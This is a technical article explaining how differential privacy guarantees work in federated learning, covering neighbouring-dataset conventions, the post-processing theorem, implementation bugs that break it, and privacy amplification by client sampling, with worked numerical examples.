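# Privacy amplification by sampling and post-processing in differentially private federated learning

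## What does a privacy guarantee in federated learning promise, and to whom?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that hold them. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client computes on its own data and sends only the result to a server, which combines the results from many clients into one shared model. The method dates from 2016. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) defines it as several entities solving a machine-learning problem together under the coordination of a service provider.

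Keeping raw data with the clients reduces what the server holds, but it does not guarantee privacy. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, describes cases where someone who knows the previous model and one client's update can work out one of that client's training examples. Finished models can also leak data, because they sometimes memorise rare pieces of their training data. The usual defence is differential privacy, in which the system adds random noise and a theorem bounds how much anyone can learn about one participant from the output.

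Noise makes the model worse, so designers look for ways to strengthen privacy without adding more. If the system chooses its participants at random and keeps the choice secret, the privacy bound improves. Once an output carries enough noise, later processing cannot weaken the bound, which seems to permit savings such as rounding every number to a few bits. Both facts hold only under conditions that depend on easily overlooked details of the training process.

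### One round of training

All the worked numbers that follow refer to a system with 10,000 clients that trains for 1,000 rounds. In each round, each client takes part independently with probability q = 0.01, a scheme called Poisson sampling. An average of about 100 clients take part per round, usually between 80 and 120, and a typical client takes part in about ten rounds over the whole run.

The server sends the current model to the chosen clients. Each client runs a few training steps on its own data and subtracts the old model from the new one to get its update, a vector with one coordinate for every model parameter. If the update is longer than a fixed bound, here 1, the client clips it to that length. Gaussian noise is then added, with a standard deviation of σ times the clipping bound in every coordinate of the sum, and here σ = 1. The client rounds its message to a grid so that it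 fits in few bits, and sends it. The server adds up the messages, divides by the expected number of participants and adds the result to the model.

The basic steps of this procedure (broadcast, local training, rounding, summing) are standard, and *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) describes them in much the same terms. The coin flips, clipping and Gaussian noise come from McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, who wanted to train a next-word predictor for phone keyboards. The division at the end also matters for privacy. When McMahan and colleagues divided by the actual number of participating clients instead of the expected number, the bound they could prove on one client's influence at least doubled.

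Not every system works in this order. In *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) have each client round first and then add whole-number noise. The different order changes the privacy argument.

### What ε and δ limit

Write M for the whole randomised procedure and M(D) for everything it releases when it runs on the dataset D. Call two datasets neighbouring if they differ in one client. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

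$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Since the pair can come in either order, the same inequality holds with D and D′ swapped.

The inequality limits how well an observer can tell from the output whether a particular phone's data went into it. Let S be the set of outputs on which the observer answers yes. The observer's true positive rate (how often they answer yes when the data was included) is then at most e^ε times their false positive rate (how often they answer yes when it was not), plus δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an observer with a 5% false positive rate has a true positive rate of at most 13.6%. With ε = 3, the limit is about 95%. The limit holds whatever else the observer knows, including the data of all the other clients.

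δ is an allowance for failure, and it needs to be small compared with one over the number of clients. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, explain the rule with a worst case. A procedure that exposes each participant outright with probability δ satisfies the definition, and among n participants it exposes δn on average. The example uses δ = 0.00001, so with 10,000 clients the expected number exposed is 0.1. With Gaussian noise, the guarantee loosens gradually rather than failing outright, and δ is closer to an accounting parameter than to the probability of such a failure.

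Differential privacy does not protect against inferences an observer could have made without the client's participation. For example, if a model trained on data from thousands of phones reveals that people in some town use a certain phrase, an observer may guess that a given resident uses it too.

### One client, not one example

The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on whether it protects a single training example or all of a person's data. Much work on private machine learning protects a single example, which is too little for text typed on a phone. McMahan and colleagues point out that one person contributes thousands of examples and may type the same password in several of them. They therefore define two datasets as neighbouring when they differ by all of one user's data.

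A guarantee for single examples implies only a weak one for whole clients. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a model with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for each example, where each user contributes at most 20 examples. The implied guarantee for a user has ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. Clipping and adding noise at the client level from the start, as the training round above does, is much better. Unless stated otherwise, ε will refer to all the data of one client.

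### How much noise, and compared with what

The sensitivity of a quantity is the most that one client can change it. Clipping puts a known limit on the sensitivity. If every update has length at most 1, removing one client moves the sum by at most 1, whatever data that client holds. The Gaussian mechanism adds normal noise to each coordinate, with a standard deviation of σ times the sensitivity.

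*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reduces the result to a one-dimensional problem. However many coordinates the model has, the client's presence shifts the sum along a single direction, and the noise in all other directions doesn't help the observer. The observer's task is therefore no easier than deciding whether one number came from a bell curve centred at 0 or from one centred at 1/σ, both with standard deviation 1. For σ = 1, the two curves overlap heavily, and an observer who wrongly reports an absent client as present 5% of the time can correctly detect a present client at most 26% of the time.

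In (ε, δ) notation, the same noise gives ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 0.00001 for one round in which the client is certain to take part. Taken alone, that pair would allow a correct-accusation rate of almost 99% at the same 5% false-accusation rate. A single (ε, δ) pair is a valid but coarse description of Gaussian noise, so careful accounting keeps the whole curve and converts to ε only at the end.

The figure of 4.4 also depends on what counts as a neighbour. There are three conventions in use:

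- Add/remove: one dataset has a client that the other lacks.
- Zero-out: both datasets have the same number of clients, but in one of them a client's update is replaced by zeros.
- Replacement: one client's data give way to arbitrary other data.

Removing a client has the same effect on a sum as replacing its contribution with zero. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) treats the zeroed record as a "ghost", and its analysis under Poisson sampling is the same for zero-out as for removal. A practical advantage of zero-out is that the number of clients can be public.

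Replacing a client requires more noise than adding or removing one because the new update can point in the opposite direction from the old one. Suppose the model has a single parameter. Deleting a client can move the sum from 1 to 0, but replacing it can move the sum from 1 to −1, twice as far. The centres of the two bell curves are then 2 apart instead of 1, correct accusations rise from 26% to 64%, and ε goes from about 4.4 to about 10 at the same δ. The designer has to double the noise to restore the original protection, as *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) also finds. In general, an (ε, δ) guarantee for add/remove implies a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee for replacement. In the example, this conversion gives a lower ε of about 8.8, but with a δ about eighty times larger.

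Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Membership* that the choice between add/remove and replacement is more than a convention. Add/remove limits what an observer can learn about whether someone took part. If the observer already knows that and wants to learn what the person's data contained, replacement is the relevant comparison. To test this, they trained models on one of two deliberately opposed records and guessed which one had been used. The guesses succeeded more often than the add/remove ε would allow, but stayed within the ε for replacement. Add/remove seems a reasonable default for a keyboard with millions of anonymous users, but not for five hospitals named on the project's website, because their participation is already public.

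Add/remove and zero-out remain the usual choices for Poisson sampling because leaving a client out of the sample has the same effect as removing it. The calculations below use them.

### What happens over many rounds

Each round releases another noisy sum about the same clients, so their privacy loss accumulates. The rule for combining the losses is called composition, and its simplest version adds the ε's and the δ's. By that rule, a client who took part in all 1,000 rounds would end with ε ≈ 4,400 and δ = 0.01.

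That is pessimistic, because independent noise partly averages out for the observer too. With Gaussian noise as the only protection, the distance between the two bell curves grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so 1,000 rounds put them about 32 standard deviations apart. That gives ε of about 630 at δ = 0.00001, which is still no protection at all. A client who took part in only ten rounds, with the observer knowing which ten, would have ε ≈ 18, which is also weak.

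### Where the noise enters, and who is looking

Who adds the noise determines whom the clients must trust. With central noise, the server receives the clipped updates without noise and adds noise to their sum. With local noise, each client adds the full amount of noise to its own update before sending it. With distributed noise, each client adds a small share, and a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum. In one common form of this protocol, pairs of clients agree on random masks that cancel when the server adds up the messages.

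For a round with exactly 100 participants, the standard deviations per coordinate are as follows.

| Kind of noise | In one client's message | In the sum | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0 | 1 | Every update, without noise |
| Local | 1 | 10 | Every update, with full noise |
| Distributed | 0.1 | 1 | Only the noisy sum |

Local noise requires the least trust but makes the sum ten times noisier than central noise does. Distributed noise matches the accuracy of central noise, but each message has little protection on its own. If the server could read a single message, its noise of 0.1 would give ε ≈ 92 for that one round. Kairouz and colleagues say the same of their own system, whose guarantee applies to the sum and depends on secure aggregation.

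One training run can have several values of ε, depending on the observer. The user of the final model sees the least. Other clients see more, because they receive the intermediate models in the rounds they join, and a group of them could piece together most of the run. The usual analysis covers both by assuming an observer who sees every noisy sum, since the final model is computed from those sums. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses this setting, treating participating clients and auditors of the deployed model as adversaries and trusting the server.

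Privacy is hardest to guarantee against the server. Under central noise, the server sees every client's raw update, so no finite ε holds against it. Secure aggregation with distributed noise fixes this, but a server that picks the clients still knows who took part, so random sampling does not amplify privacy against it. Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* that keeping the sample secret lowers ε from about 100 to about 1 for typical systems with many devices.

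The example leaves three questions open. The first is whether the protection can be undone when the server averages the noisy sums, feeds them to an optimiser and releases the final model. The second is how much ε falls over 1,000 rounds because the coin flips leave some observers unsure whether a client took part in a round. The third is whether the guarantee still holds after each message is rounded to fit in a few bits, both when each client has added all of the noise and when each has added only a tenth.

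## Why can't later processing weaken the guarantee?

The post-processing theorem states that if M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and f is any function that uses the data D only through M's output, then f(M(D)) is differentially private with the same ε and δ. During training, an optimiser turns each noisy sum into a new model. After the last round, an engineer may average the last few models, compress the average to fit on a phone and publish it. None of these steps adds noise, and averaging even cancels some, but the guarantee still holds because they don't use the data again.

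### The proof

Suppose first that f is deterministic. Take any set S of processed outputs that an observer might care about, for instance all final models that complete a certain sentence with a client's home address. Let T be the set of raw outputs that f sends into S. Then f(M(D)) lands in S exactly when M(D) lands in T, so

$$\Pr[f(M(D)) \in S] = \Pr[M(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in T] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[f(M(D')) \in S] + \delta.$$

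The inequality in the middle is the original guarantee. It applies to T because the definition covers every set of outputs. T may be very complicated, but the proof doesn't require working out what it contains.

Now let f use some randomness R of its own, as an optimiser with random restarts would. For each fixed value r, the function f_r is deterministic and the argument above applies to it. Averaging over r gives

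$$\Pr[f(M(D)) \in S] = \sum_r \Pr[R=r]\,\Pr[f_r(M(D)) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[f(M(D')) \in S] + \delta.$$

The averaging step works only if R is independent of both the data and the noise inside M. Otherwise, fixing R = r would change the distribution of M(D), and the original inequality would no longer apply.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose someone who has only the final model has a rule for deciding whether a particular phone took part. Anyone who has the noisy sums can compute the final model and apply the same rule with the same error rates, so having only the final model can't make detection more accurate. The 26% limit on detecting a present client in one round, at a 5% false positive rate, therefore also applies to any rule that uses only what can be computed from the noisy sum.

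### Divergences cannot grow either

Privacy accountants usually track a divergence, a measure of how far apart the output distributions P and Q on two neighbouring datasets are. One common choice is the hockey-stick divergence,

$$H_{e^{\varepsilon}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\left(\tfrac{P}{Q} - e^{\varepsilon}\right)_+\right] = \max_S\,\{P(S) - e^{\varepsilon} Q(S)\},$$

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. It equals the smallest δ for which the privacy inequality holds in that direction. The other common choice is the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

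$$D_{\alpha}(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\left(\tfrac{P}{Q}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

Neither can increase when the same function processes both outputs. This fact is the data-processing inequality, and one argument proves it for both divergences.

Both formulas average a convex function of the likelihood ratio P/Q, and processing can only average likelihood ratios. Suppose M has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if the client took part and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 if not. The ratios are 2.5, 1 and 0.4. If f maps the first two outputs to the same value, that value has probability 0.8 if the client took part and 0.5 if not. Its ratio is 1.6, a weighted average of 2.5 and 1. A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function (Jensen's inequality), so the divergence stays the same or falls. The argument also holds for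 a randomised f, because attaching independent randomness to the output leaves every ratio unchanged, and f is then a deterministic function of the output and the randomness.

*A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024) treats immunity to post-processing as an axiom that any sensible definition of privacy must satisfy. The axiom rules out some natural candidates, such as the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Multiplying the output by ten makes this distance ten times larger, although the multiplication reveals nothing more about the data.

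The statistician David Blackwell proved a converse. Any pair of distributions has a curve that gives the lowest possible false negative rate for each false positive rate when telling them apart. If one pair's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, some randomised processing turns the pair that is easier to tell apart into the harder one. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) concludes that the curve is the most informative measure of privacy available.

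Rényi divergences lose some of that information, even if an accountant tracks every order. Su shows this by comparing a pair of bell curves with a pair of biased coins. Take the two curves of the running example, one standard deviation apart, and two coins that land heads 73% and 27% of the time. At every order, the Rényi divergence between the curves is at least as large as that between the coins, which suggests that the curves are easier to tell apart. Yet an observer who has to guess between two equally likely cases is right 73% of the time with the coins and only 69% with the curves. Rényi accounting remains valid after processing, but it can overstate the privacy loss. (Processing can also improve a guarantee: the method in *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (2025) removes δ altogether in exchange for a somewhat larger ε.)

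### From noisy sums to a trained model

A training run produces noisy sums G₁, G₂, …, G_T. The starting model is public, so the model after round t is a function of G₁ to G_t, and everything the server produces is a function of the whole sequence. Private training on a single computer works the same way. Its standard method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), clips each training example's gradient and adds noise to the sum.

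*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* describes DP-SGD training as a series of adaptive queries. In each round, the algorithm uses the earlier noisy answers to choose a function that turns each record into a vector of length at most 1. It sums the vectors for the records in the batch, adds Gaussian noise and releases the result. Analysts bound the privacy loss of these answers, and the bound also holds for the model by post-processing.

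Analysts work from the noisy sums because nobody can write down the distribution of a neural network's weights after 1,000 rounds of training. A single noisy sum follows a bell curve whose centre one client can move by at most 1. The resulting ε may overstate the privacy loss to someone who only downloads the finished model.

Post-processing does not cover the clients' training, because the chosen clients compute new updates from their data in every round. Each new sum therefore needs its own noise, and privacy loss accumulates over the rounds. *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026), which proposes a more elaborate server optimiser, treats post-processing within a round separately from composition across rounds. If the aggregate in round t is (ε_t, δ_t)-private given the server's state so far, then the optimiser's updated internal state and the new model together are also (ε_t, δ_t)-private. Composition then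 gives a guarantee for the whole sequence of rounds.

The same reasoning covers optimisers in general. Momentum and running averages of gradients are deterministic functions of the noisy gradients, as *Federated $f$-Differential Privacy* (2021) points out, so optimisers such as Adam and AdaGrad cause no further privacy loss. Pillutla and colleagues extend the argument to noise that is correlated across rounds, where each round cancels some of the noise from earlier ones. Every gradient they release depends only on noisy outputs up to that round, so the guarantee covers the gradients and all intermediate models together. An average of saved models (checkpoints) can therefore be published under the same guarantee, as can a copy of the final model with its parameters rounded to four bits. Rounding each client's message before the server adds them up needs a separate argument. Choosing the best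 checkpoint by testing on the clients' raw data is not post-processing, and neither is tuning a compression method on that data.

The server has to add noise before it runs the optimiser. *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers* (Ganesh, McMahan and Thakurta, 2025) considers a server that instead runs Adam on exact gradients and adds noise to the result. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If a coordinate has been zero for a long time and one example then makes it non-zero, Adam can take a step about 30 times the usual size, however small the value and however large the batch. The same value also influences later steps through the running estimate. The noise needed to hide these effects would be impractically large. When the server adds noise first, a client's influence is limited before the gradient reaches Adam.

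### When the function touches the data again

The theorem requires that f access the data only through the private output, and a single line of training code can break this condition.

Dividing the noisy sum by a fixed number, such as 100, is post-processing, but dividing it by the number of clients who took part is not, because that number comes from the data. Suppose the model has one parameter and 99 clients each send an update of 1, so the average is 1. If another client joins and sends −1, the average drops to 98/100 = 0.98, a change of 0.02. With a fixed divisor of 100, the change would be 0.01. In a round with only one other participant, the average could fall from 1 to 0. McMahan and colleagues therefore never let the divisor fall below a preset minimum when they divide by the actual total.

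If a server adds noise meant for the sum and then divides by the true count, the size of the noise also reveals the count. Suppose a million of the model's parameters, such as those for words that nobody typed, receive no update in a round. Their released values are pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1/100 if 100 clients took part and 1/99 if 99 did. The two differ by 1%, and a million samples are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 0.07%. An observer who knows the other 99 participants can therefore tell whether the last client joined.

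Even the expected number of participants can leak if the code computes it from the data. With q = 0.01, a system with 10,000 clients divides by 100 and one with 9,999 clients divides by 99.99. The noise differs by only 0.01%, but over 1,000 rounds those unused parameters supply a billion noise samples, which would make this a detectable difference of more than four standard errors. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), an audit of differential privacy software, found this kind of problem in Opacus, a widely used library for private training. Opacus calculated its normalising factor from the length of the dataset, which is private under add/remove. The audit recommends that users state the dataset size themselves. A public round number is enough, since a slightly wrong divisor only changes the effective learning rate.

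A clipping bound computed from the raw updates can weaken the guarantee even more. Suppose the server sets the bound to the median length of the raw updates. If 50 clients have updates of length 0.2 and 49 have updates of length 0.9, the median is 0.2. If one more client joins with an update of length 0.9, the median becomes 0.55, and the server cuts the other 49 long updates to 0.55 instead of 0.2. If all 50 long updates point the same way, the sum moves by 49 × 0.35 plus the new client's 0.55, or about 17.7. Noise scaled to a bound of 0.2 or 0.55 cannot hide a change of that size. The server can avoid this by fixing the bound in advance, choosing it from public data or earlier noisy sums, or estimating it with noise and including that estimate's privacy loss in the total.

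Choosing hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that training does not learn, raises the same issue. Suppose a team trains two models with different learning rates, tests both on the clients' raw data, and publishes the better model with its learning rate. Each model is private on its own, but if the two score equally well on everyone else's data, one client's data determine which learning rate the team publishes.

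Bu and Liu (2025), in *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy*, list this leak among the drawbacks of grid search, which means trying many combinations of settings. Most existing work ignores this privacy loss, according to *DC-SGD* (2025). The simplest remedy is to count every run towards the privacy budget. With 20 runs and Gaussian noise as the only protection, each run needs √20 ≈ 4.5 times as much noise to keep the total guarantee unchanged. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) instead uses a randomised rule for when to stop trying new settings, which makes the tuning itself private, with a definite privacy loss. However, the search may miss the best settings because the results are noisy and the number of trials is limited. Methods with fewer settings to tune have an advantage once tuning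 counts towards the budget.

### The price of non-private pre-processing

Unlike post-processing, pre-processing can weaken the privacy guarantee. If a program fills in missing values with the average of the whole dataset, changing one record changes every filled-in value. Two datasets that differed in one record may then differ in thousands, so a guarantee for neighbouring datasets no longer applies directly.

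Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, calculate how much protection remains. Their calculation uses how many records can change when one original record changes, and how far each can move. For a mechanism that adds Laplace noise to a dataset of 10,000 records, with 1,000 missing values filled in with averages, their bound multiplies ε by about 1.22. A cruder analysis that treats all 1,000 filled-in records as arbitrarily different would multiply ε by about 1,000. Their bound is much tighter because one record barely moves the average.

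Removing near-duplicates weakens the guarantee more, because a record that disappears has changed completely. By the same bound, if the largest group of near-duplicates has five members, ε grows by a factor of 11, which is no improvement on the crude analysis. In the worst case, the records are just far enough apart to count as distinct, but all are close to one point that is not in the dataset. If a record is added at that point, the program deletes every other record. Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) built an attack on a similar idea, and Hu and colleagues report that it made the measured privacy parameter of DP-SGD more than five times worse.

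The small privacy losses therefore depend on the data being well behaved. Hu and colleagues handle the exceptions by running a private test first, and the program produces no output if the dataset appears too close to a bad case. The test adds to the privacy loss, but the resulting guarantee holds for every dataset.

Federated learning avoids part of the problem because the clipping bound limits what a phone contributes to the sum, however the phone removes duplicates from its own messages or rescales its own features. The problem remains when the processing of one client's data depends on another's, for example when hospitals standardise blood-pressure readings with an exact average over all of them. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* recommends making such mistakes easier to spot by putting clipping and other data-dependent preparation in one phase of the code, and summing and noise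 in a separate block that receives only the bounded results.

### Two private releases that reveal everything

A function can also break the guarantee by reusing the noise. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) gives an example in which one algorithm releases f(D) + N, where N is noise from a suitable distribution, and another releases N. The first is private because of the noise, and the second is perfectly private because N contains no information about the data. Anyone who has both outputs can subtract N and get f(D) exactly.

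The proof for randomised functions requires a function's other inputs to be independent of the noise in the private release. Subtraction is harmless in itself, but subtracting N from f(D) + N breaks this requirement because N is that noise. The usual composition rules don't help either, because they require the second release to be private even for someone who has already seen the first, and that person can recover f(D) from N.

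A real system could make this mistake by publishing a log that contains the random seed for its noise, or by using the same seed in two runs, one with a certain client and one without. If both runs start from the same model and choose the same other participants, the difference between their first noisy sums is that client's exact clipped update. Feldman and colleagues raise the example because the number of messages in a round and the noisy sum depend on the same random choice of participants. Adding noise to the count and accounting for its privacy loss separately is therefore not enough.

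### What happens to accuracy

Post-processing preserves privacy but can make the output less accurate. Suppose a count's true value is 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The noisy count averages 0, but if an analyst replaces negative results with 0, because a count cannot be negative, the average rises to about 4. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022), a survey, shows the same effect in a set of population counts, where the correction also makes the error larger for some counts than for others.

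*Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (Zhu, Van Hentenryck and Fioretto, 2020) studies a common correction for census data. County populations must add up to the state total, but noisy counts generally do not, so statisticians replace them with the closest set of numbers that does. This replacement, called a projection, counts as post-processing only if the state total is public, because using a secret total would mean using the private data again.

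If the only requirement is that the counts add up correctly, projection causes no bias. Any noise vector is as likely as its opposite, and the two produce equal and opposite errors after projection, so the errors cancel on average. Requiring the counts to be non-negative as well breaks this symmetry and introduces bias, which is small when every true count is large compared with the noise. Zhu and colleagues consider a state with 33 counties, the smallest with a count of 348, and Laplace noise of scale 5. They prove that the bias is at most 0.29 and measure it at 0.06.

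Projection onto a known total also reduces the variance of each count, multiplying it by 1 − 1/n for n counties. A variance of 200 before projection falls to 186.67 in Arizona, which has 15 counties, and to 199.21 in Texas, which has 254. A county in Arizona gets a slightly more accurate count than one in Texas, although both have the same privacy guarantee. *Post-processing of Differentially Private Data* (2022) derives upper and lower bounds on how unequal the bias can become when the counts must also be non-negative.

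Noise distorts Adam's estimate of how large each coordinate of the gradient usually is. The estimate is a running average of squares, and squared noise does not average out to zero. Ganesh and colleagues calculate that it adds ζ²σ²/B² to every coordinate, where ζ is the clipping bound and B the batch size. In the running example, this is 0.0001. If the model has a million parameters, the true mean square of a coordinate is at most 0.000001, a hundredth of that. Adam's estimates are then almost the same for every coordinate, so it behaves much like an ordinary optimiser with momentum.

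Subtracting the known bias does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but in a large model it leaves many of the estimates negative, which an average of squares cannot be. Ganesh and colleagues trained a small language model with several proposed corrections, and most did worse than uncorrected Adam on the noisy gradients. The one that did better uses Adam's estimate from earlier rounds to rescale each gradient before clipping and adding noise, and then reverses the scaling. Using that estimate causes no additional privacy loss because it comes only from earlier noisy gradients.

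## Why does choosing clients at random strengthen the guarantee?

In any one round of the running example, a given phone has a 1% chance of taking part. The other 99% of the time, the noisy sum contains nothing about it. An observer who doesn't know whether the phone was chosen has to allow for the likely case that it wasn't, even when the sum looks as if it includes the phone's contribution. Talwar and colleagues call this plausible deniability.

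If the phone is certain to take part, an observer with a 5% false positive rate detects it at most 26% of the time. If the phone instead has a 1% chance of being chosen in each round, an observer using the same rule answers yes 26% of the time in 1% of rounds and 5% of the time in the rest, which averages to 5.2%. This is so close to the false positive rate that the observer learns almost nothing from a single round.

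### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private when one client is added or removed. Before M runs, each client enters the round by its own coin flip with probability q, and nobody sees the coins. The combined procedure is then (ε′, qδ)-differentially private, where

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\bigl(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\bigr).$$

M can be any private procedure, including one that the designer cannot change. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, give the example of Apple's and Google's data-collection software, whose privacy parameters are hard-coded. Someone who finds the resulting guarantee too weak can strengthen it by submitting only a random sample of the data.

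To prove the theorem, compare a dataset that contains a certain client with one that doesn't. Let Q be the distribution of the output without the client, and P₁ the distribution when the client is in the dataset and its coin lets it in. If the coin keeps the client out, the round runs as though the client didn't exist, so the output has distribution Q. With the client in the dataset, the output is therefore a mixture:

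$$P = (1-q)\,Q + q\,P_1.$$

Now subtract e^ε′ times Q, using e^ε′ = 1 + q(e^ε − 1):

$$P - e^{\varepsilon'}Q = (1-q)Q + qP_1 - Q - q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)Q = q\,(P_1 - e^{\varepsilon}Q).$$

Because M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, P₁(S) − e^ε Q(S) is at most δ for any set S of outputs. Hence P(S) − e^ε′ Q(S) is at most qδ, which proves the theorem in this direction.

The key step is choosing ε′ so that the leftover copies of Q cancel. Balle and colleagues point out that a more obvious argument, which bounds the divergence of a mixture by the average divergence of its parts, shrinks δ but leaves ε unchanged.

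### The other clients flip coins too

One step needs more care. M's guarantee compares two fixed sets of clients, whereas P₁ and Q both average over the random inclusion of everyone else. Let T be the set of other clients who take part, w(T) its probability, and i the client in question. Then

$$Q(S) = \sum_T w(T)\Pr[M(T)\in S], \qquad P_1(S) = \sum_T w(T)\Pr[M(T\cup\{i\})\in S].$$

For each T, the sets T and T ∪ {i} differ in one client, so M's guarantee applies to that pair. Multiplying each inequality by w(T) and summing gives P₁(S) ≤ e^ε Q(S) + δ. This is the joint convexity of the hockey-stick divergence, which means that mixing several pairs of distributions with the same weights can't produce a pair that is easier to tell apart than every original pair.

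The weights have to be the same in both sums. They are, because client i's coin carries no information about the other coins.

### The reverse direction

The definition also requires the inequality with the two datasets swapped, that is, Q(S) ≤ e^ε′ P(S) + qδ. M's guarantee gives P₁(S) ≥ e^−ε (Q(S) − δ). Putting this into the mixture,

$$P(S) \ge (1 - q + qe^{-\varepsilon})\,Q(S) - qe^{-\varepsilon}\delta.$$

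Dividing by the bracket isolates Q(S) and leaves a δ term of at most qδ on the other side. We still need to check that 1/(1 − q + qe^−ε) is at most 1 − q + qe^ε. The product of the two brackets is 1 + q(1 − q)(e^ε + e^−ε − 2), which is at least 1 because e^ε + e^−ε is at least 2.

The protection in this direction is usually far better than the theorem promises. Q makes up 99% of P, so Q(S) ≤ P(S)/0.99 for every S. This gives an ε of about 0.01 and a δ of 0, even if M adds no noise. An output may be strong evidence that a phone is in the dataset, but it can't be strong evidence that the phone is absent, because a phone in the dataset is still left out of 99% of rounds.

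The proof also covers zero-out, but replacement is harder. Under replacement, both outputs are mixtures that share Q but have different parts, P₁ and P₁′. After the cancellation, P₁ must be compared with a blend of Q and P₁′. The formula still holds if M's guarantee covers both P₁ against Q and P₁ against P₁′ at the same ε and δ. In the running example it does, because a replacement client could send a zero update. The replacement ε then falls from about 10 to at most 5.4. This bound is loose because it treats Q as though it were as far from P₁ as P₁′ can be. If M's guarantee covers only datasets of equal size, it doesn't cover leaving a client out, and Balle and colleagues get a much more cumbersome bound.

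### How much the guarantee improves

With q = 0.01, the formula gives the following values.

| ε if the client is certain to take part | e^ε | 1 + 0.01(e^ε − 1) | ε′ with sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.00105 | 0.00105 | 95-fold |
| 1 | 2.718 | 1.0172 | 0.017 | 59-fold |
| 5 | 148.4 | 2.474 | 0.91 | 5.5-fold |
| 10 | 22,026 | 221.3 | 5.4 | 1.9-fold |

Sampling each client with probability q replaces the ratio e^ε with a weighted average of e^ε and 1, so the new privacy parameter is ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). When ε is small, e^ε − 1 is close to ε, and the new parameter is about qε. When ε is large, sampling only subtracts about ln(1/q) from ε, which is 4.6 for q = 0.01. The change between the two regimes comes at about ε = ln(1/q).

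Sampling does little for a mechanism that provides little privacy on its own. Applying the amplification formula once to an ε of 100 lowers it only to 95.4. Talwar and colleagues calculate a fall from 100 to 1, which is possible only because the amplification acts within each round, before the privacy losses add up.

The Gaussian noise in the running example gives ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 0.00001, which the theorem turns into ε′ ≈ 0.58 at δ = 0.0000001. That δ is a hundred times smaller than the example needs. The same noise also gives ε ≈ 3.1 at δ = 0.001, and starting from that pair, the designer gets ε′ ≈ 0.20 at δ = 0.00001. Balle and colleagues state their results for the whole curve of such pairs, called the privacy profile, partly to allow this choice. For one round of Gaussian noise, 0.20 is the exact worst case, because the main step of the proof is an equality.

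Sampling without noise satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = q, the sampling rate, because a client's data can affect the output only if that client is sampled. But a δ of 0.01 then permits a system to publish the raw updates of the 100 or so clients it picks in each round. Li, Qardaji and Su (2011), in *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy*, exclude this case by requiring δ to be smaller than the sampling rate.

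Full participation gives stronger privacy than sampling when the average update is equally noisy. If all 10,000 clients took part and the noise were 100 times larger, the average update would be exactly as noisy as in the sampled round, but ε would be about 0.027 instead of 0.20. Sampling reduces the number of phones needed in a round from 10,000 to 100, and because they are chosen at random, the guarantee weakens much less than it otherwise would.

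No tighter formula holds for every M. Balle and colleagues prove this with a mechanism that reports whether a certain client is in the batch and is correct with a fixed probability. For ε = 1, that probability is 73.1%. If the client is not in the dataset, the mechanism outputs "yes" 26.9% of the time. If the client is in the dataset and q = 0.01, it outputs "yes" 27.36% of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1.0172, which matches the value in the table.

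### Where the result came from

*What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008), by Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, used the argument before the formula appeared. Its algorithm learns parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of bits is odd or even. Each labelled example is a linear equation about the hidden subset. The algorithm picks each example with probability p = ε/4, solves the equations from the chosen examples and outputs one of the solutions at random, without adding noise.

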